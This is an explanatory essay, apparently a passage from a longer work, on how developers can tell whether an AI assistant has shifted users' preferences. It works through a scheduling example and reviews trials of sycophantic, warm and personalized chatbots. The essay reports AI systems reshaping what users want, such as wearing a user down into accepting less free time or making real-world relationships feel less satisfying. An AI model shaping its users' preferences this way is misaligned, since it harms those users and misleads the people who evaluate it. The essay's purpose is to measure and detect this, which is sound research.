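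Past ratings are also influenced by the system that collected them. People mostly rate what a recommender has shown them, so, as Adomavicius and colleagues point out, the ratings are a skewed sample of what they would think of the whole catalogue. Displayed predictions also anchor the ratings. The same researchers tried seven ways of displaying predictions. Graphical displays weakened the effect, and it was stronger when the prediction had the same format as the answer (stars for stars), but no display removed it. A question about swapping work for dinners is asked without a predicted answer that could anchor the response.

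Some users will make up an answer when asked about trade-offs, because few people have ever considered how many dinners a promotion is worth. Asking twice catches some of these answers, since invented ones tend to change the second time. The developer can also show the user a few pairs of complete calendars before she starts using the system and check whether the weights she gave predict which ones she picks.

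### When the outcome has features nobody asked about

Suppose the assistant's calendar also lets the user sleep better, but nobody asked her about sleep beforehand. Scoring only work and friends gives sleep a weight of zero, which is surely wrong. If we ask her now how much sleep matters, she will answer from her current preferences, which the assistant may have changed.

The developer often doesn't need the exact weight. By her baseline preferences, the assistant's calendar was 0.6 points worse than the alternative with more dinners. Suppose the assistant's calendar scores 8 for sleep and the alternative scores 5. If sleep gets a share *s* of the total weight, and work and friends divide the rest in the same proportions as before, the difference becomes −0.6(1 − *s*) + 3*s*, or 3.6*s* − 0.6. The assistant's calendar scores higher if sleep should get more than a sixth of the weight.

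The developer can report that threshold and then ask similar people who have not started using the assistant what share they would give to sleep. If most say about a third, the omission mattered and the verdict changes. If their answers range from a twentieth to a half, the developer cannot settle the comparison from the recorded baseline and should say so. Developers can make such gaps rarer by ending the first interview with an open question about what else could go well or badly.

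### How noise imitates adaptation

Suppose the two sets of answers correlate at 0.7 across users. This correlation is their test-retest reliability, and a value of 1 would mean that every user kept exactly the same position relative to the others. At 0.7, noise alone can produce changes in the answers that look a lot like adaptation.

Someone who scores far above average the first time probably is above average, but error probably raised her score too. Her error on the retest is as likely to be downward as upward. If answers are equally spread out both times, her expected distance from the mean is 0.7 times what it was. A person first measured at 2 standard deviations above the mean should score, on average, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above it on the retest, even with no real change. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

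In the scheduling example, suppose that users' weights on friends average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The user's 0.60 is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and her expected answer next time is 0.54. That drop alone would raise her computed score for the assistant's calendar from 5.0 to 5.3. Individual answers also vary around 0.54, mostly between 0.40 and 0.68, so a later weight of 0.45 would not show that her preferences had changed. The 0.20 she reports after months with the assistant is far outside that range.

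The errors roughly cancel across all users, so they do not shift the group's average weight. But they produce a false decline when a developer selects users by their first answers, for instance by looking at those who cared most about friends and finding that they now care less. Users selected for a first answer of 0.60 will average about 0.54 on the second, and about 0.54 again a year later if nothing has changed. Measuring change from the second answer removes the false decline.

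### An apparent change in fixed preferences

Users' choices can select people or items in the same way, and this is harder to spot. For decades, psychologists did not account for it in the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. In this experiment, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two with similar ratings or ranks, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item typically rises and the rejected one falls. Researchers took this "spread" as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

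Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argue that the experiment can produce a spread even when nobody's preferences change. They assume only that preferences guide both people's ratings and their choices, and that the ratings contain some noise. The choice then reveals a preference that the first ranking understated and the second will probably capture better.

Their simplest illustration concerns an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds. Put in terms of fruit, a child who seems to like an apple, a banana and a cherry equally chooses the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. In the experiment, 37% of the children took the item they had rejected. That is fewer than the half one might expect if rejecting an item had no effect on a child's liking for it, but it is no evidence that the children changed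 their minds. If they had even slight preferences to begin with, only about a third should take the banana. Three items have six possible orders of preference, and choosing the apple over the banana fits three of them: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The cherry ranks above the banana in two of those three.

Chen and Risen then ran the art-print version with a new control group. Eighty students ranked 15 prints twice and chose between the two they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice after the first ranking, as usual. The control group made it after the second, so the choice could not have affected either ranking. In the usual order, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the control group, the prints that students later chose and rejected had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places, and the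 difference between the groups was not significant. The control group's two rankings correlated at 0.86, so even fairly reliable answers can still produce a large false effect.

In that study, students made twelve choices and expected to take home only one of the posters they picked, so perhaps they had little to rationalize. In a second study, 100 students were told they would certainly get the poster they chose. The spread was 1.94 places when the choice came between the two rankings and 0.94 when it came after both. The difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.06), but it suggests that choosing itself had some effect.

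A developer can make the same mistake with an assistant's suggestions. Users who accept a suggestion for a fuller working week probably cared more about work all along than their first answers indicated. If the developer compares those answers with later ones, accepting the suggestion will seem to have made these users keener on work. The second pre-use answers help here too, because they already reflect the users' stronger interest in work. They help less if users give them on the same day they decide whether to accept the suggestion, because a passing mood could affect both.

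### What remains after the correction

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) reproduced the problem with simulated people whose true preferences never changed. Their ratings of chosen and rejected items clearly spread apart after hard choices between equally rated items, but barely did after easy choices. Researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that people justify difficult decisions to themselves. More noise in the first rating made the false effect larger, so measuring the baseline carelessly makes the problem worse.

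Chen and Risen had also offered a mathematical proof, which was wrong. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, traced the error to a step that assumes the expected gap between two items in the second rating equals their gap in the first. Regression to the mean usually makes the expected second gap smaller. In one of their examples, one item's true rating is between 1 and 3, the other's is between 2 and 4, and each reported rating can be off by one point. A first gap of 5 is then possible only if the reported ratings were 0 and 5 and the true ratings were 1 and 4, so the expected gap in the second rating is 3.

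Fixed preferences can therefore produce a false shift in either direction. In Alós-Ferrer and Shi's simulations, the chosen item seemed to gain when the two items had started level or nearly level, and to lose when they had started further apart. They prove the first result for items with identical first ratings. They agree that the experiment is flawed but think the old findings remain informative, since noise need not have pushed them all the same way. This is only partly reassuring because, as they note, experimenters usually offered choices between items that started close together, where the false shift tends to be positive. The error in the proof also does not affect the result from Chen and Risen's control group, in which the spread appeared before the choice.

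Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that had dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of ordinary free-choice experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021) pooled 43 studies that corrected for it, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no sign that unpublished studies that found no effect explained the result.

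Not every kind of choice seems to have this effect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran a large preregistered experiment with lotteries that paid real money. People first chose between a target lottery and one that was clearly better or worse, so the researchers could decide at random who would choose the target without deceiving anyone. Later, people chose between the target and a new lottery with different strengths. Those who had chosen the target earlier picked it almost exactly as often as those who had rejected it. But the first choice involved no trade-off, so people had nothing to justify, which may be why it didn't affect the later choice.

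Making a difficult choice probably does change what people like, by about two thirds or less of the amount the uncorrected experiments suggested. It is less clear whether the change lasts. One study retested people after three years, but Izuma and Murayama note that it reported no significant difference from its control condition then, and that the noise in people's answers may have changed over that time. They also warn that comparing two groups who both made choices is not completely reliable, because answers might be noisier in one condition than in the other. This leaves slightly more doubt about Gilbert and Ebert's finding that people grow fonder of things they cannot exchange, although the random assignment in their study still supports it.

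### Recorded and remembered baselines

If nobody recorded the user's preferences, a developer could ask her to remember them. Asking can be reasonable even when a record exists. In the late 1970s, the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues argued for the retrospective pretest, in which people who have finished a training course rate how skilled they were before it. Someone who takes a course in listening may find out only there how badly she used to listen. Her first-day rating is then too high, and comparing it with her last-day rating hides her progress. If she rates both her earlier and her current skill on the last day, she applies the same standard to both.

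Researchers who study quality of life during illness use the same idea under the name "then-test". After treatment, a patient rates her current quality of life and re-rates what it was before treatment. This is meant to correct for response shift, a change in how she judges her own life. She may use the rating scale differently (recalibration), care about different things, or understand a word like "health" differently. Only the first is a problem with the scale. The second is what an AI developer would call a change in preferences, and the then-test handles it badly.

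Suppose the scheduling user's calendar scored 5 for work and 6 for friends before she used the assistant. She rated it 5.6 at the time, and she now rates the assistant's calendar 7.0. By her baseline preferences, the assistant's calendar is 0.6 points worse than the old one. The developer asks her to rate the old calendar again.

| What changed | Old calendar, rated then | Assistant's calendar, rated now | Old calendar, rated now | Apparent effect of the assistant |
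|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her use of the scale (2 points more generous) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| Only her preferences | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.2 | +1.8 |

In the first case, the then-test gives the right answer. In the second, it gives a gain of 1.8 points, because the user now judges both calendars by the preferences the assistant gave her. Subtracting the two original ratings would have given the developer a smaller gain of 1.4. A researcher who attributed every difference between the two ratings of the old calendar to scale recalibration would also misread the drop from 5.6 to 5.2, since the user's use of the scale never changed.

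These figures assume that she remembers the old calendar perfectly. If she believes her priorities don't change, she may remember having always cared mostly about work, which hides the shift. If she believes the assistant greatly improved her life, she may remember the months before it as worse than they were, which exaggerates the benefit. What she sees on the screen can also influence her account of the past. Adomavicius and colleagues report that a displayed prediction also changes people's ratings of films they saw in the past.

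A dated record of a user's preferences is much better than her memory of them, but asking for the memory as well can still be useful. If she insists that she always gave work a weight of 0.8, and her recorded weight was 0.4, she hasn't noticed the change, which makes it harder to believe that she chose it.

### Testing for a change in the scale

A developer who has recorded preferences still needs to know whether a higher rating comes from new preferences or more generous scoring. Survey researchers face a related problem when they compare people, since one respondent may call their health "good" while another who is equally healthy calls it "fair". *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) credits King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon with introducing one remedy in 2004. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale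 they use for themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the ratings should show how people use the scale differently.

To apply this to one person over time, the developer has the user rate a few imaginary people's calendars before she starts and again when she rates her own. The choice of calendars matters because her rating of a lopsided calendar also depends on how she weights work and friends. If a calendar has equal scores for both, her weights don't affect its rating, so the rating changes only when she uses the scale differently.

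| Imaginary calendar (work, friends) | First rating | Later, if only the scale changed | Later, if only preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 8, 3 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 3, 8 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

A developer can separate the two explanations with the first or third row, but not with the middle row, which resembles the user's own calendar. A developer who includes both the first and third rows can also recognize when both explanations apply. For example, if the rating of the balanced calendar rises by half a point, half a point of the rise in the user's own rating probably comes from the scale.

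The method assumes response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that people use the scale in about the same way for the imaginary person as for themselves. The scheduling user would violate it if she judged strangers' calendars strictly but judged her own leniently because she had helped to set it up. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the vignette in the same way. When the same person rates it twice, she must understand it the same way both times. If she has come to count a work lunch as time with friends, the balanced calendar may no longer look balanced to her.

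In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested the first assumption. Members of an internet panel described their own health and rated it. In a later interview, they rated vignettes that were really descriptions of their own health. If people use the scale consistently, the two ratings should agree. A developer could run the same test by showing the user her own calendar under another name. *Slipping anchor?* proposes tests of both assumptions.

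Such checks are worthwhile because even widely used vignettes may not work. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) notes that many existing vignettes have not been formally evaluated against the two assumptions. A developer who writes new ones about calendars or chatbots should expect to test them.

### Where the record itself misleads

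After allowing for noise and the scale, the developer can detect a departure from what the user said she wanted. That departure may not be harmful, because her original wishes may have been mistaken. She may have put so much weight on dinners because she believed her friends would drift away if she saw them less than once a week. If they turn out to be loyal anyway, her recorded weights still penalize every missed dinner, even though she wanted the dinners only as a way to stay close to her friends.

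Asking about ends instead of means would have avoided some of this. A weight on "staying close to friends" would still be valid after she learned that closeness takes fewer dinners than she thought, but closeness is harder for an assessor to measure than the number of dinners. The developer therefore has to trade ease of scoring against how well a feature holds up when the user's beliefs change. Recording both kinds of feature, with a line about why each matters to her, makes it easier to see later which of her answers depended on a mistake.

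Some learning changes what a user wants. A user who has never managed anyone may give leadership no weight, then take on a team at the assistant's suggestion and find that she loves it. By her baseline preferences, this counts for nothing. The score does not distinguish her from a user whom the assistant wore down until she stopped asking for evenings off. Only further tests that separate learning from adaptation can do that. Training on such scores would be worse than reporting them, because of the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

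The baseline may also be recorded too late. Suppose an earlier assistant had moved the user's weight on work from 0.4 to 0.6 before she switched to the new one, whose developer then records 0.6 as her baseline. At that weight, the new assistant's calendar scores 6 × 0.6 − 3 = 0.6 points higher than the alternative with more dinners, but at her original weight it scores 0.6 points lower. Asking her twice would not reveal the shift, since she will give the same answer both times, and the high test-retest reliability may make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

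For this reason the developer should record which assistants and recommenders each user has relied on and for how long. If people with long histories give systematically different weights from newcomers, earlier systems may have shaped their baselines, though early adopters may have differed from the start. If the developer also supplied the earlier assistant, it may still have answers the user gave before she began using that assistant. Those answers are free of that assistant's influence, but because they are older, they are a weaker substitute for her untreated preferences.

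## Comparing with users the system did not affect

Recorded preferences go out of date. The scheduling user's weight on work would have risen from 0.4 to 0.5 even without the assistant. A developer can't get the 0.5 from the user's old answers, or from her current ones, because the assistant has since moved her to 0.8. The best available substitute is a group of control users, comparable people whom the assistant did not affect. They have lived through the same months, so ordinary events have had the same chance to change their preferences.

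Suppose the scheduling user is typical of everyone who received the assistant (the treated users). Suppose also that control users ended up as she would have without the assistant, with a weight of 0.5 on work and the calendar that scores 5 for work and 6 for friends.

### Why each group's own satisfaction is not enough

The obvious comparison is to ask people in each group how satisfied they are with their own calendars. Treated users answer 7.0, and control users answer 5.5. If a lottery decided who got the assistant, the assistant caused the 1.5-point gap, but this doesn't mean it made calendars 1.5 points better, because some of the gap may come from the change in users' preferences.

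But control users would also rate the assistant's calendar 5.5, so by their preferences it is no improvement. The lottery guarantees that the assistant caused the gap in ratings, but not that it did so by producing a better calendar. In a drug trial, the drug may lower a patient's blood pressure, but it doesn't affect the gauge that measures it. Here, the assistant has changed the preferences that users rely on to rate their calendars.

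This problem arose with friendships in a recent trial. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week trial, which randomly assigned 1,364 people to four groups. One group used no AI. The other three discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot, which affirmed one group's views, challenged another's and stayed neutral with the third. People with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one.

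Their social lives may have become worse, or they may have begun to judge them by a stricter standard. They spent about as much time with others as the neutral group did. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, and this accounted statistically for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers conclude that the change was in perception rather than behavior. That is plausible, but spending as much time with others doesn't show that the time was as good, and the researchers didn't have people from one group judge the social lives of the other.

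### Having both groups judge both outcomes

The developer can remedy this by showing both calendars to people in both groups. Each person then has to judge at least one calendar she did not live with, which creates other difficulties, but the developer gets four ratings instead of two.

| Judges | Assistant's calendar | Alternative | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control users | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
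| Treated users | 7.0 | 5.2 | +1.8 |
| Preference-shift effect | +1.5 | −0.3 | |

Each row gives an outcome effect, and each column gives a preference-shift effect. The outcome effect under untreated preferences, estimated from control users, is 0. The original comparison used only the 7.0 and the 5.5 in opposite corners of the table, which differ in both the calendar and the judges.

Comparisons within a row are more trustworthy than comparisons within a column. If treated users have also become half a point more generous with the scale, they report 7.5 and 5.7. The difference between their ratings is still 1.8, because the generosity cancels out. But the differences within the columns become +2.0 and +0.2, so the apparent effect of the preference shift on the alternative changes sign. A developer who wants to interpret the columns should also have both groups rate an imaginary calendar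 with equal scores for work and friends, to reveal the half-point difference in generosity.

Treated and control users may also know different things. Treated users may have learned that their friends don't mind meeting less often, while control users still worry about it. The developer should give both groups the same facts about how each calendar turned out before asking them to judge it. Otherwise the developer will mistake some of what treated users learned for a change in their preferences.

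### Splitting the gap

Control users rate their own calendar 5.5, and treated users rate theirs 7.0. One way to work out how much of this 1.5-point gap comes from the calendar and how much from changed preferences is to start with the control users' rating and change one thing at a time until we reach the treated users' rating.

If we change the calendar first, control users rate the assistant's calendar 5.5, a gain of 0. Changing the preferences then raises the rating to 7.0, so this order attributes the whole gain of 1.5 to the change in preferences.

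If we change the preferences first, the rating falls by 0.3 to 5.2, which is how treated users rate the alternative. Changing the calendar then raises the rating by 1.8 to 7.0. The total gain of 1.5 is therefore 1.8 from the calendar minus 0.3 from the change in preferences.

Both sums equal 1.5, and neither contains a mistake. They differ because the effect of new weights depends on the calendar. When the weight on work rises by 0.3 and the weight on friends falls by 0.3, a calendar's rating changes by

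0.3 × (work score − friends score)

For the assistant's calendar, this is 0.3 × (8 − 3) = 1.5. For the alternative, it is 0.3 × (5 − 6) = −0.3. The 1.8-point difference exists only because treated users have both a calendar full of work and a new fondness for work, so any rule for dividing it between the two changes is a convention. Labor economists face the same ambiguity when they split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to qualifications and a part due to how employers reward those qualifications.

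One compromise is to average the two orders, which credits the calendar with 0.9 points and the changed preferences with 0.6. This isn't neutral because, like Pettigrew's average of a person's selves, it counts preferences that the assistant induced. An assistant that pushed its users to care only about work would raise the calendar's credit from 0.9 to 1.5 without changing any appointments.

Collecting more data won't determine which order is correct either. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Someone then has to choose which preferences count. A developer who chooses untreated preferences also chooses the order. She judges the change of calendar by control users' preferences, so she credits the assistant with 0 points and treats all 1.5 points as adaptive contamination.

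### Setting up the groups

The trial should enroll only people who are willing either to use the assistant or to go without it. The developer should record their baseline preferences before assigning them at random, because people who have just learned that they won't get the assistant may describe their preferences differently out of disappointment. Random assignment is needed because customers who sign up for a scheduling assistant probably cared more about work to begin with than people who don't.

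The developer then decides what control users get instead of the system. They might keep their old calendar software or receive a simpler assistant. A recommender has to show something, so random recommendations can stand in for no system. A simpler assistant keeps control users from feeling left out, but it can hide the change the developer is looking for.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for five days. The chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations for some people, a survey about their lives for others, and no personal information for the control group. How competent, useful and close people found the chatbot changed over the five days, mainly because they kept using it rather than because it was personalized. Comparing the personalized groups with the control group would therefore miss most of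 the change. Some of the change could also have come from answering the same questions every day, which the trial couldn't rule out because everyone in it used AI.

In the scheduling example, suppose control users use a simpler assistant that raises their weight on work from 0.5 to 0.75. They would judge the full assistant's calendar 6 × 0.75 − 3 = 1.5 points better than the alternative, although people who had used neither assistant would judge the two calendars equal.

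### How long to hold users out

A holdout, the period during which control users go without the system, should last as long as the use that the retrospective rating covers, because preferences may take time to change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a companion by using humor, showing emotion and talking about itself. They adjusted the model's internal activations directly to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

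In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a warmer or colder version of an AI system for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. By the end, people with the warmer versions were more interested in future AI companionship than people with the colder ones. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the version they talked to made no detectable difference to that interest a month later, so a developer who tested only one session would have missed the effect.

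Satisfaction changed over the month as well. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. The developer should therefore measure both satisfaction and preferences several times. In a very long holdout, though, control users miss a product that might help them and become more likely to find another.

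### Hiding where each calendar came from

Judges shouldn't know which calendar the assistant produced. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which people were less satisfied with supportive messages when researchers labeled them as written by AI. A label could also lower or raise ratings of a calendar, and the effect could differ between the groups because treated users have grown used to the assistant.

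The developer should remove names and any formatting that reveals a calendar's source, present the calendars in random order, and hide the source from anyone who scores their features. Treated users will recognize their own calendars, so they should also judge other people's. Each judge should see a different random selection from both groups. If everyone judges the same two calendars, the trial will show precisely how those two compare but very little about the assistant.

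Users will know they have been using an assistant, but the developer can wait until the trial is over to tell participants what it was testing. Akbulut and colleagues told participants which kind of chatbot they had used only after the last session.

### How many people to recruit

For a comparison of average ratings between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

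SD is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and the difference is the smallest one the developer wants to detect reliably. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

Detecting a difference of 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 2 takes 2 × 7.85 × 4 ÷ 0.25, or about 251 users per group. If a tenth of those recruited will drop out, the developer needs to recruit about 279 per group. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many users, about 1,005 per group.

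Measuring the outcome effect under untreated preferences takes fewer people, because each control user rates both calendars and the developer can compare her two ratings. If the two ratings correlate at 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 2, and about 126 control users are enough to detect an average difference of half a point. Testing whether treated and control users differ in how much they favor the assistant's calendar (the 1.8 against the 0) again takes about 251 users in each group.

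The estimated difference in this example is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to +0.25 based on 251 control users. The developer can say that the calendars differ by no more than about a quarter of a point when judged by untreated preferences, but not that they are exactly equal.

Real trials often need more people than the formula indicates. Akbulut and colleagues wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. For a single test, the formula gives about 234 people per group. They aimed for 380, based on simulations that used a stricter threshold to allow for testing many outcomes.

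### When the assistant reaches the control group

Control users may have friends who use the assistant. If it keeps declining dinner invitations for those friends, control users will also have emptier evenings, and may get used to having them. Control users may also start using a competing AI product. Of the people Kirk and colleagues recruited, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. It will become harder to find a control group that has had no contact with AI.

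Such contact makes the assistant look better than it is. If 30% of control users adopt a rival that moves their weight on work to 0.8, the group's average weight becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. These judges would credit the assistant's calendar with an outcome effect of 6 × 0.59 − 3 = +0.54 instead of the correct value, 0.

If treated friends or other AI products have influenced the control users, those with more treated friends or more hours on other products will have moved further from their baseline preferences than the rest. A developer can limit contact through friends by assigning each office or circle of friends to a single group, but this requires more people because colleagues resemble each other. Dropping the control users who took up a rival product is a poor fix, because people who look for another assistant probably differ from those who don't.

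### When the wrong people leave

Unequal dropout can look like a preference shift. Suppose half of the treated users start with a weight of 0.3 on work and half with 0.7, and the assistant changes nobody's preferences. Half of the users at 0.3, who care more about friends, dislike their crowded calendars and quit. The average weight among those who remain is 0.57 instead of 0.50, so they rate the assistant's calendar 5.8 instead of 5.5. The assistant seems to have made people care more about work, but the average rose only because some users who cared less about work left.

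Different completion rates in the two groups are a warning that the groups may no longer be comparable. Similar rates do not rule this out, because different kinds of people may have left each group. The recorded baseline preferences are a better check. If the people who left the treated group cared more about friends than the people who left the control group, the remaining groups are no longer comparable.

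In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished. If 11% of a group is missing, the group's true average on a scale from 0 to 10 could lie anywhere in a range 1.1 points wide, depending on how the missing people would have answered. The extremes are unlikely, but the range is more than twice the half-point difference for which the developer sized the trial. It is usually worth paying people who have stopped using the assistant to return for the final questions. Analyzing only people who completed every session loses the protection these answers provide against bias.

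### When earlier use carries over

To recruit fewer people, a developer might give half of them the assistant first and the other half the assistant second, so that everyone provides ratings with and without it. This works for a treatment whose effects end when it ends, but changed preferences may persist. Someone who had the assistant first may still give work a weight of 0.8 after it is taken away. She would then rate the alternative calendar 5.2, whereas a person who had never used the assistant would rate it 5.5.

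If people judge the same calendars differently depending on which period came first, that is a sign of carry-over, and the developer should use only the first period, treating it as an ordinary trial with two groups. A break between the periods may not be enough to prevent carry-over. In a randomized experiment reported in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They continued to use it much less after the experiment ended.

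Existing customers cause a similar problem when they serve as control users. If a developer takes the assistant away from people who have used it for two years, they still carry whatever changes it has already made to their preferences, so newcomers make better control users.

### When judges have different tastes

Random assignment can still put more people who love their work in one group. If control users have an average weight of 0.53 instead of 0.50, their outcome effect is +0.18 instead of 0. The developer can detect such an imbalance from baseline preferences and adjust for it. The imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, but only if users were assigned at random. Comparing a million volunteers with a million people who declined would only measure their original difference very precisely.

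Control users' ratings are harder to interpret when the assistant tailors each calendar well to its user. For example, it may schedule early meetings for someone who likes mornings. A control user who hates mornings will rate that calendar poorly, even though it suits its owner. A developer could mistake the low rating for proof that the owner has adapted to a bad calendar.

To check whether people simply rate other people's calendars lower than the owners do, the developer can have control users judge one another's calendars. If they rate them one point lower than the owners do, a similar gap for the assistant's calendars is not evidence that the owners' preferences adapted to the assistant. The developer can improve the comparison by matching each calendar with judges whose baseline preferences resemble the owner's, including on details such as mornings.

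### Why the method yields only averages

Researchers cannot observe what preferences a user of the assistant would have had after the same six months without it. They instead measure the preferences of other people who did not use it, and the lottery makes the two groups similar on average.

The average change does not show how much each user changed. Suppose half of the control users give work a weight of 0.3 and half 0.7, while half of the treated users give it 0.6 and half 1.0. The average is 0.3 higher among the treated users. Every treated user may have moved up by 0.3, or those who would have been at 0.3 could have moved to 1.0 while those who would have been at 0.7 fell to 0.6. Both possibilities produce the same two groups, so collecting data from more people would not distinguish them.

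Kirk and colleagues' results illustrate the limit. They classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. By comparing warm versions with cold ones, they estimated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version, but they could not tell from the trial which person it was.

A developer can narrow the estimate for a particular person by using control users who resemble her. If control users who started with a weight of 0.4 now average 0.5, 0.5 is a sensible guess for the scheduling user. But if their current weights range from 0.3 to 0.7, the rating she would have given the assistant's calendar without its influence could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.5. Correcting her rating from 7.0 to 5.5 is therefore right on average for people like her, but may be wrong for her.

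Averages can also hide disagreement about the outcome. An outcome effect of 0 could mean that every control user is indifferent between the calendars, or that half prefer the assistant's by 1.2 points and half prefer the alternative by 1.2 points. The developer should report how many control users preferred each calendar along with the average.

### What trials with real users have measured

Few trials separate changed preferences from changed satisfaction, and some that may seem relevant measured only satisfaction. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British participants talked to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most sought advice about health, careers or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared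 with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had also given some advice. By then, well-being did not differ between the groups.

Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, which is a retrospective rating. Those who had followed advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The difference was just as large in the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Without that group, a developer might have taken the difference as evidence that advice on personal problems works. About 95% of participants returned for the second session, with no sign of unequal dropout, so dropout is unlikely to explain these results. The trial did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed, so the two groups could have reported equal well-being while using different standards for what counts as doing well.

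Ibrahim and colleagues measured something closer to a preference: how inclined people were to seek personal advice from the chatbot and from those close to them. People usually favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the affirming chatbot than with the neutral one, a modest effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This comparison leaves out the group that used no AI, so it estimates the effect of affirmation, not of having a chatbot to confide in.

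The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured satisfaction and wanting separately, and the two diverged. The warm versions' appeal faded over the month, but interest in future AI companionship was 5.8 points higher at the end than with the cold versions, on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for initial interest. Sadness at the end of conversations was also 6 points higher. The month of conversations with a warmer chatbot did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

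In the scheduling example, changed preferences raise the rating, so high satisfaction may be a sign of them. The results from Kirk and colleagues suggest also looking for them where satisfaction is lower, because a system can make people want more of it while they enjoy it less. Their measure concerns only the chatbot, so it does not show whether people came to want different things from their friendships or their work.

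The best evidence from 2026 that conversations with AI change preferences comes from a 28-day study by Shi and colleagues with OpenAI. Each day, 981 people talked with an AI for five minutes on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. The researchers measured before and afterwards how much people preferred AI to humans for discussing personal issues. Preferences shifted toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The passage of time and repeated questioning are unlikely to explain the shift, since both would also have affected people whose conversations stayed impersonal. But everyone used AI, so the study has no comparison group for estimating what people would have preferred without these conversations.

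Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments that are closer to the design this correction needs. People said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The analysis covered 944 people. They rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had preferred the AI beforehand. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whichever they had preferred before.

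A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have missed this change among the people who had asked for a human. It may not strictly be a change in preferences, though. Some people probably expected a clumsy machine and found a competent one. If so, they learned something about AI but still want the same things from a conversation. Asking them which qualities they value in a listener, as well as which listener they would choose, would help distinguish a change in preferences from a change in beliefs about AI.

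The Facebook experiment is older and concerns a social network, not an AI assistant, but it matches the two-way comparison most closely. People have to compare having Facebook with not having it to say what it is worth to them, so both groups in effect judged both outcomes. Allcott and colleagues found that after four weeks, people who had deactivated Facebook valued it less than people who had kept it. Those who had deactivated it also reported higher well-being, which is a change in satisfaction, but their lower valuation is evidence about the standard itself.

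Some of those people may have learned that they could manage without Facebook, and others may have lost a habit. Either way, the answer depended on whom the researchers asked. Economists often estimate the value of a free service from how much its current users would need to be paid to give it up, and Allcott and colleagues warn that this method may overstate the value. A developer who asks only current users what they think of an assistant may overestimate its value in the same way.

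## Asking raters to judge alternatives they did not experience

Once everyone who might use an assistant already has it, a developer can no longer recruit control users, but can still ask current users to compare their outcome with an alternative, which is better than asking how satisfied they are. A user who rates her calendar 7.0 may not know what else the assistant could have done with those months. The developer can show her an unexperienced alternative, meaning an outcome she could have had but didn't, and ask which of the two she would rather have had. This gives her information she lacked, but it doesn't undo a change in her preferences, and it depends on how well she can judge an outcome she has only read about.

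### How to run the comparison

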